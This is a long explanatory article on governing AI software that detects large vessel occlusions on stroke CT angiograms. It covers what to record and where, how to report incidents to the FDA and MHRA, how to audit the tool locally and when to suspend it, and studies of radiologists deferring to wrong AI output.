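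A colleague's finding of no blockage on the images is real evidence, but some doubt may remain. On the earlier illustrative figures, the woman's chance of an M2 blockage was about 26% after the tool gave no alert. A negative reading by someone who finds four in five blockages would lower that to no less than about 7%, still well above the threshold for asking one more person to look.

No AI-specific rule covers this situation, so what follows is a judgement based on the referral pathways. The physician should tell the senior colleague that the signs remain unexplained and propose a joint call to the thrombectomy centre. If the colleague refuses, the physician should still ask another qualified person to look, such as the stroke neurologist on call. Some centres restrict who may refer. An older version of North Bristol Trust's *Stroke Thrombectomy Referral Criteria* required a stroke consultant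 to do it in person, and under a rule like that a junior doctor would need to find another consultant willing to ring. (Whether the law protects staff who go over a senior's head is a separate question.)

Asking for another opinion does not give the physician authority to act alone. A physician who cannot interpret the CTA should not transfer the patient against the advice of everyone who has interpreted it, or give thrombolysis while a qualified reader still suspects a bleed.

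If the thrombectomy specialist declines the patient because the centre is full or closed, the physician should call the next centre. If the specialist declines because of the software's result, the physician should ask them to open the images. If the specialist has read the whole CTA and sees no clot to remove, the patient stays, and the team keeps examining her and calls again if she gets worse.

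## What should be recorded, and where should errors be reported?

By the time the woman's ambulance leaves, a specialist has found a clot on a scan that triggered no AI alert. An investigator would need three records to learn what happened, because each leaves something out.

| Record | Who makes it | What it should hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's notes | The treating clinician | The signs, the output as the clinician saw it, the reasons, the calls and the treatment | Cases in which nobody questioned the output |
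| Radiology report | The radiologist or other authorised reader | What the images show, and any weakness in the scan | What the clinicians knew and did before the report |
| Software log | The software, automatically | Version, times, output, failures | Whether anyone saw the output, and the final diagnosis |

### What to write in the notes

Radiology bodies' main guidance on AI contains no form for recording a disagreement over a stroke scan. The list below is a proposal, based on what an auditor, supplier or regulator would later ask for.

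- The tool and its version.
- The output, the time the software finished and the time the clinician saw it. If the analysis had not finished, the entry should read "no result" or "still running", not "no alert".
- What the clinician saw, meaning the signs and any images. A whole CTA on a workstation is different from one flagged picture on a phone.
- The reason for acting against the output. "Disagreed with AI" is no use to an auditor, but "bypass surgery on that side" is.
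- Whom the clinician consulted, when, and whether that person opened the images.
- The action.
- The final diagnosis, which someone adds later as a separate, dated entry.

If the physician estimated the chance of an LVO before opening the application, the entry should also include that estimate, because nobody can reconstruct it honestly afterwards. Staff can write the entry once the urgent calls are over. They need to write one only when they act against the application's output or disagree about it, since the log covers the other scans.

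The first sample entry follows the woman's case, with an arrival time of 14:00. The names and the product are invented.

> **14:50.** ExampleLVO 4.2 completed its analysis of the 14:12 CTA and gave no alert. I saw the result at 14:24. The CTA has not yet been reported. Before opening the application, I suspected LVO and estimated the probability at 50%, because her NIHSS was 18, her right arm and leg were weak, she had no speech and her eyes were turned to the left. I called the thrombectomy centre at 14:24. She had thrombolysis at 14:28. Dr Khan, a stroke physician at the centre, opened the full CTA and at 14:34 saw a clot at the start of a dominant left M2 branch. Dr Lewis, a thrombectomy specialist, accepted her at 14:40. The ambulance is on its way. **Next day, 09:15.** An angiogram at the centre confirmed the left M2 clot. An incident report has been filed.

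The second concerns a man whose alert a radiologist dismissed.

> **03:10.** ExampleLVO 4.2 issued an alert for the right M1 on the CTA of 02:31, and the alert was seen at 02:40. The patient had tingling in his left hand and an NIHSS score of 1. The ambulance service was warned of a possible transfer at 02:42. Dr Osei, the on-call radiologist, read the full CTA at 02:55 and found the right M1 severely narrowed but open, unchanged from the CTA of March last year. Dr Marsh, the stroke neurologist, re-examined the patient at 03:05 and found no new signs. The transfer was cancelled. The patient will have neurological checks every 15 minutes, and Dr Marsh is to be called if the score rises. **Two days later, 11:30.** MRI showed no new stroke. The final diagnosis was transient ischaemic attack, with known right M1 narrowing.

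The second entry names the evidence that justified dismissing the alert, and says what would reopen the question.

### What the radiology report should say about the tool

The report needs at most a sentence or two about the software. In the man's case, the radiologist could write, "The LVO software flagged the right M1. The artery is severely narrowed but open." Without that, the stroke team, who received the alert first, couldn't tell whether the radiologist had considered the alert or was unaware of it.

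The main radiology bodies give different guidance on recording AI output. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), which apply in the UK, require reports to identify AI-generated content clearly. A named human author must check that content and take responsibility for the report. This requirement does not mention alerts that the radiologist rejects. The American College of Radiology asks each practice to decide whether readers should report the AI's output and say whether they agreed with it. It notes that some US states may require them to report the output.

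*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. It advises hospitals to consider telling the referring clinician or the patient about a problem with the AI if it is serious enough. None of the recommendations covers the wording of reports.

Patients seem to want a full explanation when a doctor disagrees with the AI. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a single-centre survey, 201 of 222 respondents (90.5%) thought the doctor should give one. People usually say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation, so the figure probably overstates how much they would miss one. Even so, a two-sentence explanation in the report is worth the short time it takes to write.

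The Royal College of Radiologists also says that an AI-generated format should not imply scrutiny that did not happen. A report of "no LVO" based only on the lack of an alert would imply such scrutiny. If the radiologist changes a report that someone has already opened, the hospital should keep both versions, document the change and notify the relevant users. This would apply if the woman's local report had missed the M2 clot and the radiologist corrected it after the thrombectomy centre's call.

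### How long to keep the output

The American College of Radiology lets each practice set its policy on keeping AI output, but advises against permanently storing output that no physician has incorporated into the normal reporting process. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from 2026, proposes sending the AI results to the hospital's image archive and reporting system, after which the AI platform would delete its copy of the images. The draft sets no period for keeping the results.

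According to Cuocolo and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires hospitals that use stroke-detection AI to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a hospital should check which ones already apply to its product.

Six months is too short for a stroke audit, because a small hospital may see only a handful of LVOs in that time. The American advice creates a different problem, because an audit needs all the outputs that no physician has incorporated, including alerts that nobody mentioned and unflagged scans that nobody questioned. A hospital can follow the advice and still run the audit by keeping the full log as quality data, outside the patient's permanent record. The college itself lists monitoring data among the documents that a practice should hold for each tool.

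Some evidence supports keeping the AI's output out of the patient's file. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the researchers told them the results would be deleted rather than kept in the file. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, adds that results in the image archive can reach referring doctors who don't know how accurate the tool is.

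The log also has to identify the software version that analysed each scan. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and CT scans, according to *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. The inventory lists the company, brand, current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and its current version. Recording only the year isn't precise enough to establish which version analysed a particular scan.

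### Reporting inside the hospital

The missing alert did the woman no harm, because the physician did not wait for it, but it should still be reported as an incident. A physician who trusted the tool more might have left her scan in the queue. The Royal College of Radiologists counts an event as an adverse incident if it caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment.

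Whoever discovers the error should report it in the hospital's ordinary incident system (Datix, in many NHS hospitals) and include the scan's identifier. The clinical safety lead then checks whether the same fault could affect other patients that day, and warns staff if it could. The department sends the supplier the software version, the times and the error log. In their joint statement, the five societies ask vendors to give users a named contact for reporting errors. Hospitals should get this name before an error occurs.

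The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to report incidents independently of the vendor, so they need not wait for the vendor to accept that anything went wrong. It also wants radiologists to discuss AI errors at their regular learning meetings.

An error report should cover more than the software, as one of the college's hypothetical cases shows. A child with a brain bleed waits several hours for a scan report because the triage tool does not cover children. The radiographer had noticed the bleed but assumed the tool would move the scan up the queue. The department keeps the tool for adults and changes its reading list so that every child's head CT goes straight to the top. The department would probably have missed that solution if staff had blamed only the algorithm in the error report.

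### Reporting in the United States

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* give hospitals and manufacturers different duties.

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death suspected to be related to the device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | A serious injury related to the device | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
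| Hospital | Summary of the year's death and injury reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or one that FDA designates | FDA | 5 work days |

Reporting deadlines run from the day the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event, except for the yearly summary. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the woman's hospital would have no legal duty to report the missing alert. It could still report it voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme, and the FDA invites such reports in its letter on LVO software. Hospital staff should normally follow their employer's reporting procedure.

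Telling the manufacturer about an error starts a formal process, even when the hospital isn't required to report it. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in, among other things, a device's performance or safety, so emailing "your software missed this clot" is enough. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint to decide whether it must be reported to the FDA.

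If the physician had waited until morning and the woman had permanently lost her speech, the hospital would have had to consider whether the device contributed to a serious injury. The event could be reportable even if the software worked as labelled and the mistake was the staff's. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that user error and inadequate labelling can both be grounds for a report.

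### Reporting in the United Kingdom

Hospital staff in the UK report device problems to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme, while manufacturers use a separate portal. The MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* gives examples of serious incidents that may be reportable. In one, an AI triage tool fails to identify signs of acute stroke on brain images, leading to an incorrect, delayed or missed diagnosis. In another, a diagnosis is missed after someone uses a triage tool for a purpose its manufacturer had ruled out.

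The woman received her diagnosis promptly, but the manufacturer may still have to report her case. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* requires manufacturers to report an incident that might lead to death or serious deterioration in health if it happened again, and advises them to report if in doubt. Whether a missed M2 clot qualifies might depend on whether the product claims to cover M2. The hospital can submit its Yellow Card and leave that question to the manufacturer and the MHRA.

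NHS organisations must also manage the risk locally under the DCB0160 standard. The hospital keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways an IT system could harm patients, how serious and likely each one is, and what the hospital does to prevent it. One hazard for an LVO tool would be "staff treat the absence of an alert as a negative scan", and the control might be an urgent human reading of every stroke CTA. After the woman's case, the clinical safety lead should check whether that control worked or whether the outcome depended on which physician she happened to see. Other hospitals do not see the log, so an entry there does not replace a Yellow Card report.

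The current version of DCB0160, 3.2, dates from 2018, when NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extended the standard to medical devices. A revision is likely. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all its focus groups found critical gaps, including in the governance of AI, and that monitoring after installation needed strengthening. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. For now, NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standard, but a 2025 change in the law allows future versions to impose a stricter duty to comply.

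### Why so few errors reach regulators

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's public database of device problems for reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. They found 943 reports, linked to 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products, and most were about a laboratory system for identifying microbes or a home glucose monitor. Only two of the 943 were classified under QAS, the FDA's code for radiological triage and notification software.

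By comparison, Andersson and colleagues counted 40 missed blockages in one region with ten hospitals. Most of these misses would not have required a report in the United States, because a radiologist often found the clot and a miss does not always cause serious injury. Even so, two reports in 14 years cannot be a realistic count of the harm or near-harm from a whole class of software.

More reports would not give an error rate either, because the database does not record how often hospitals use each device. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. It concludes that such reports cannot give a reliable estimate of how common harm is. It also cites a study which found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%).

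Missing details make the reports harder to use. Of the reports Babic and colleagues examined, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. None gave the location of the event. Neither of the two deaths reported had a known connection with the device.

The low numbers probably have several causes. Hospitals need not report harmless malfunctions, and a doctor who finds a tool unhelpful may ignore it. Many users also do not know the rules. In a European survey that Cuocolo and colleagues cite, only 29% of AI device users said they were familiar with the regulations on devices and their monitoring. British reporting may be no better for other kinds of AI. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that the MHRA had found no Yellow Cards about AI scribes, which write up consultations.

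Even with more diligent reporting, a single missed LVO would not prove that a tool had malfunctioned, because a tool with a sensitivity of 87% is expected to miss 13 in every 100. Babic and colleagues similarly note that a device's prediction may have been sound even if it gave a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. The hospital can establish whether a device is performing worse than it should only by comparing many outputs with many diagnoses, which it is well placed to do.

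### How to audit the tool locally

The five societies' joint statement cites a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI's accuracy. Reviewing only the cases in which staff and the tool disagreed makes the tool look better than it is, but those who do check may be tempted to do this because staff have already noticed those cases.

Suppose a hospital had 50 patients with an LVO last year. The tool flagged 41 and missed nine. Radiologists found six of those nine in their first reports and missed the other three. An audit of disagreements would include only six of the tool's misses, giving a sensitivity of 41 out of 47, or 87%. The true figure is 41 out of 50, or 82%. The three patients left out of the audit probably also waited longest for treatment.

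Override records have the same gap, because they leave out cases in which a clinician wrongly trusted the output.

A better audit starts from the scanner's list of stroke CTAs, because the software's log may omit scans that never reached it. The auditor records whether each scan produced an alert, no alert or no result, and compares that with the final diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard where possible, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as an alternative. For stroke, the best available reference is usually a second reading of the CTA by an expert who cannot see the tool's output, together with later scans and any angiogram. The angiogram alone can mislead, because a clot may dissolve before the procedure and make a correct alert look false.

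Rereading every scan takes time that many departments do not have. The college's simpler option is to check only the scans that the AI flagged. This gives the share of alerts that were correct, but it cannot find LVOs that the AI missed. A department short of time could instead fully review every scan that had an alert, no AI result, a reported LVO or a later diagnosis of LVO, plus a random sample of the rest. The college also accepts that an audit that only measures change over time may not need an expert ruling on every case, if the method stays the same.

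The audit should count the cases the tool adds as well as those it misses. The college suggests an "enhanced detection rate", the share of all confirmed cases that the AI found and the original report missed. In Andersson and colleagues' region, this rate would be about 19%. A hospital with a similar rate would lose those extra detections if it switched the tool off.

### What 20 correct results can prove

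Suppose the audit covers 20 patients with an LVO and the tool flagged them all. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a tool that misses some LVOs can easily have a run of 20 without a miss. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139**

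The tool could therefore be missing up to about 14% of LVOs. This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning a tool with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a result this good.

| LVOs audited, with no miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single miss among the 20 would raise the bound from 14% to 22%.

Scaringi and colleagues' hospital had two LVOs in about a month. At that rate, collecting 20 would take ten months and collecting 59 almost two and a half years. The supplier may well have updated the software by then. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 analysis found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had already received version updates.

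Hospitals that use the same version of an AI tool can pool their results. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry that helps NHS trusts find others with the same tool. The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) describes Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor performance. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of average performance, but it can hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

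Hospitals can also keep a fixed set of old scans, including as many LVOs as they can find, and run it through the software after every update. The joint statement by the five societies describes this method. It produces results within days but cannot detect problems caused by new patients or a new scanner.

### When to suspend the tool

The governance group should decide which results will trigger action before it sees them. Otherwise, members may explain away misses or seize on a single one, depending on whether they already like the tool. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves thresholds to local decision. As an illustration, it suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits of a chest X-ray tool could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. Chance could explain that rise if each audit covered 100 scans, but almost certainly not if each covered 1,000.

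The triggers below are illustrative, for a tool that the hospital accepted with a sensitivity of 85% for carotid and M1 clots.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed carotid or M1 LVOs | 6 or more in a batch of 20 | Suspend alerts and investigate |
| Scans with no result | Twice the usual monthly share | Treat as an outage and call the supplier |
| Share of scans with an alert | Doubles or halves after an update | Reread the affected scans; suspend if they confirm a fault |
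| Death or serious injury to which the output may have contributed | One case | Review the same day and decide whether to suspend |

If the tool's sensitivity is 85%, it will miss an average of three LVOs per batch of 20, and six or more in about 7% of batches. If its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, a trigger of six misses will detect the fall in only about 58% of batches. A trigger of four misses would detect it in 89%, but in about 35% of batches it would also suspend a tool whose sensitivity is still 85%. Any trigger involves this trade-off when batches are this small.

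The share of scans with an alert is useful because staff can check it weekly without waiting for final diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate to nearly half of all studies. The AI had not changed, and recalibrating its threshold solved the problem.

The share of alerts that are correct is a poor trigger on its own. It can be low simply because few patients have an LVO, as at Scaringi and colleagues' hospital.

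If the product allows it, a hospital can suspend a tool by hiding its alerts from clinicians while leaving the software running, so that the audit continues, and can keep the image-sharing function that transfers depend on. The group should also decide in advance on the conditions for restoring the alerts. One reasonable condition is that the corrected version finds the clots its predecessor missed and does at least as well on the rest of the fixed set.

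## Do radiologists follow AI when it is wrong?

A tool's error usually harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. The missing alert for the 70-year-old woman would do little damage if the reader still searched every M2 branch as carefully as on any other scan. Experiments suggest that many readers would not. In studies that analysed the AI's errors separately, wrong output usually made some readers more likely to give the wrong answer, and experience protected them only partly. Nearly all this evidence comes from mammograms, X-rays and aneurysm scans. No published experiment appears to have deliberately given readers wrong LVO output and counted how many followed it.

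### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

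| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When AI gave 12 wrong suggestions for grading mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three of the grades right, and a very experienced one got five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Dratsch told the society that it was surprising to find these radiologists affected at all.

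The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by a wrong suggestion, because every reading came with a suggestion and the study has no unaided score for comparison. Beginners did almost as well as experts when the suggestions were right, presumably because they had been shown the answer. Part of the fall therefore comes from losing a helpful suggestion, and the rest from being misled by a wrong one. A wrong grade also isn't the same as a missed cancer, since neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart.

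In a later study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw the altered grade before choosing their own followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they graded the mammogram before seeing the AI's grade, they wrongly revised their answer in 61 of 180 (34%). The 36% probably includes some readers who would have chosen the neighbouring grade anyway. The 34% is harder to explain that way, because those readers had already chosen a grade without the AI.

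### False findings on scans of the brain's arteries

Of the experiments that isolated the AI's errors, the closest to stroke detection used MR angiography, which shows the brain's arteries. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. A commercial product, mdbrain, had marked suspected aneurysms, and on half the scans at least one mark was wrong. These were the product's own errors, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. It had mistaken normal anatomy for aneurysms, including loops in an artery, tiny side branches and funnel-shaped openings where a branch begins.

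Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). Nobody told them that the study was about wrong marks, and before starting they saw five examples in which the AI was right.

The three least experienced readers were residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology. In 19 of 30 readings (63%) without the AI, they gave the falsely marked spots a rating of 1. With the AI, they did so in 7 of 30 (23%). The three board-certified radiologists did so in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three neuroradiologists did so in 19 readings both times.

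The residents also acted on their doubts. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 9 of the 30 false findings when reading alone and for 21 when the AI had marked them. They recommended catheter angiography, which is invasive, once with the AI and once without it. The more experienced readers' recommendations did not change significantly.

The residents found 69% of the true aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Across the three residents, that is about 11 more detections, against 12 more unnecessary MRI recommendations. Using the software looks worthwhile on these 20 scans. But Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms at about 2%, and among ordinary patients the unnecessary MRIs would far outnumber the extra aneurysms found.

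The neuroradiologists' result is reassuring, but thirty ratings from three people can't rule out a modest effect. All three knew they were looking for aneurysms, and they worked in a quiet setting without a queue of other scans. The reference standard was the agreed opinion of two senior neuroradiologists, because only one patient had undergone catheter angiography.

Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, which makes their study more relevant to stroke than its subject might suggest. Clinicians often receive an LVO alert on their phones before anyone has opened the CTA. A trainee who then sees a narrowed artery on the flagged side may find it as hard to call the artery open as the Munich residents found it to call a loop normal.

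None of the scans in the experiment were chosen because the AI had missed an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. Some, though, said that having the software encouraged complacency.

### When the tool misses something

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the same readers on both kinds of AI error. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them. Eye-tracking cameras followed their gaze. The tool had missed the cancer on 14 of the mammograms and had marked 14 that were free of cancer, a far higher proportion of errors than a screening service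 would see.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). The readers were experienced, and having seen the same mammograms six weeks earlier might, if anything, have helped them.

The same readers did better with the AI on the 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 alone and five or six with the AI. The wrong marks themselves can hardly have helped, but one published example suggests a possible reason for the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a suspicious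 area on that mammogram without the AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case they were still relying on the tool, this time with a good result.

The eye-tracking results are weaker evidence than some reports imply. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes paused slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47). On the wrongly marked mammograms, each pause was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). AuntMinnie attributes the shorter pauses to the missed cancers, but the study's abstract links them to the wrong marks. Differences this small could hardly have kept readers from seeing a third of the cancers. Some readers probably looked straight at the cancer and, seeing no mark beside it, decided it was harmless.

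Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the investigators acknowledged other limits. They tested one company's product, and the readers had little experience working with AI. Readers who knew the tool better might have learned where it fails, but they might also have come to trust it more, which concerned a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial.

A radiologist can reject a false mark by checking one place on the scan. To find an abnormality the tool has missed, the radiologist has to search the whole scan as if the tool didn't exist, because nothing on the screen points to it. On a stroke CTA, a radiologist who cuts that search short is most likely to miss small M2 clots, which the software is also most likely to miss.

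### Software and readers on stroke CTAs

Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, measured how LVO software affects its users. They recruited 21 NHS clinicians, mostly stroke consultants, along with geriatricians, radiologists and trainees. Each clinician saw CTAs from 20 patients, ten of whom had an LVO, with a short description of each case. The clinicians read some of the scans with Brainomix's e-CTA and some without it, then swapped at a second session at least two weeks later. Only 12 completed the second session.

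With the software, sensitivity for LVO rose from 82% to 94% and specificity from 75% to 91%. Readers were also more confident and about ten seconds faster per case.

These figures depend on Nagaratnam and colleagues' decision to score every request for a second opinion as an error. Readers could also answer that an LVO was present or that it was absent.

| | Readings | Wrong answer | Asked for a second opinion |
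|---|---|---|---|
| LVO present, without software | 169 | 20 | 14 |
| LVO present, with software | 161 | 3 | 9 |
| No LVO, without software | 169 | 13 | 28 |
| No LVO, with software | 161 | 6 | 9 |

The fall in missed LVOs, from 20 to 3, is the most convincing result. Most of the apparent gain in specificity came from readers asking for help less often. When the investigators excluded the answers in which readers asked for help, specificity rose only from 88% to 94%, a difference that chance could explain.

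Asking a colleague is the right thing to do when a clinician is unsure about a CTA. The software reduced requests for a colleague's opinion from 12% of readings to 6%. This saves time when the output is correct, but when it is wrong, a clinician who would otherwise have called a specialist may feel sure enough not to. The study does not show how often this happened, because it does not report how many scans the software got wrong or give separate results for them.

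The published counts allow a rough check of whether readers followed the software's mistakes. Each scan had about 16 readings with the software. If the software had missed one LVO and every reader had followed it, that scan alone would have produced about 16 wrong answers, but readers gave only three across all ten patients with an LVO. NICE's older figure for Brainomix's sensitivity, about 84%, implies one or two misses in ten. Either the software did better than that on these scans, or the readers caught most of its misses, which would be very good news. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The change in individual readers' accuracy with the software ranged from a gain of 44 percentage points to a loss of 10, so at least one clinician did worse with it.

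The investigators chose scans that suited the product, leaving out poor-quality images, clots in more distant branches and strokes at the back of the brain. They also told the readers that any blockage would be at the front. Three of the nine investigators work for Brainomix, and one of them, a stroke physician, wrote the case descriptions. The improvement may still be real, but the study tested readers mainly where the software should be right. It gives little idea of what they would do with an M2 clot on a blurred scan.

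Zhou and colleagues, who reviewed LVO software for plain CT, warn that automation bias may be a particular problem where non-experts read scans first or where staff read them out of hours. This concern is reasonable but untested. To test it, researchers could take CTAs on which a real tool had missed a clot and have the same clinicians read them with and without the tool's result.

### Who changes their mind, and why

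In most of these experiments, less experienced readers were easier to sway. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced pair of radiologists followed 42% of the altered grades they saw before deciding, and the most experienced pair followed 30%. Each group had only two readers, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction matches the results from Cologne and Munich.

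Radiographers show the same pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers examined X-rays of the arm and hand with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. One of the wrong diagnoses had a confidence of 99.3%.

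After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the students reported changing their minds in 33% of cases and the radiographers in 19%. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, both groups gained 13 to 15 points. Only the gain was statistically significant, so the harm from wrong advice is uncertain in this study. Each person saw just three examinations, and 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone. Accuracy before any AI advice was close to chance, and people who are partly guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

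Trust in the AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Nobody had told them the right answers, so they seem to have noticed for themselves that the AI was unreliable.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten Romanian radiology residents why they had changed their grades after seeing AI output. The residents, who had 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, first graded 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw their own grades alongside a commercial tool's output and could revise them. They changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings, just under 10%.

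In 79 of those changes (37%), the residents said the AI's output had led them to notice something they had overlooked. In 70 (32%), they had trusted the AI over their own judgement, and in the rest the reason was something else or unclear. Looking again at a marked spot gives a resident new evidence, while deferring to the AI means repeating any mistake it makes.

These residents also had more information than the tool, which analysed only two-dimensional mammograms. They could view tomosynthesis as well, which shows the breast in thin slices. A physician who examines a patient with severe stroke signs and then defers to software that analysed only the CTA is in a similar position.

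When the tool found nothing, the residents changed the grade in 79 of 1,460 readings. They lowered it in 67, under 5% of the readings, which is a far smaller effect than the drop among the British screening readers. The two results are compatible because most breasts in which a tool finds nothing have nothing serious in them, whereas Taib and colleagues looked only at the ones that did.

More often, the residents kept their grade but changed how sure they were. This happened in 325 readings, and in 83% of these the reason was trust in the AI. Across the whole study, confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. No group reread the images without AI, so some of that rise may have come from seeing them a second time. If AI output does make trainees surer without making them more accurate, that could also explain why the stroke clinicians asked for fewer second opinions.

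The residents were most open to influence when they were already unsure. They changed 27% of the grades they had given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, and under 4% of those they had given with a confidence of 5. The CTAs that a trainee is unsure about at night are likely to include some with small M2 clots.

Some of this deference has little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A radiologist may well give too much weight to an alert for the same reason that a junior doctor gives too much weight to the opinion of a consultant who hasn't looked at the scan.

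### Why the results conflict

In the summer of 2026, *Radiology* published two studies a week apart that seemed to contradict each other. One was the full report of the British eye-tracking experiment. According to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the other found that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had also found that readers judged a set of 150 mammograms better with a real AI tool.

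Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Studies that average over all scans tend to find a benefit, because the tool is right on most of them, while studies that isolate the scans it got wrong tend to find harm. The Munich residents showed both effects, finding more aneurysms but also accepting more false positives.

| Study | Source of the errors | Scans on which the AI was wrong | Effect on those scans |
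|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of the last 40 | Far fewer correct grades, even from experts |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Real AI, with some grades altered | 30% altered | Readers followed about a third |
| Kim and colleagues | Real product | 10 of 20, all false findings | Residents misled, neuroradiologists not |
| Taib and colleagues | Real product | 28 of 60, half of them missed cancers | Fewer cancers found; false marks did no net harm |
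| Rainey and colleagues | Experimental AI | 9 of 21 | Small falls in accuracy, larger in students |
| Nagaratnam and colleagues | Real product | Not reported | Not reported |

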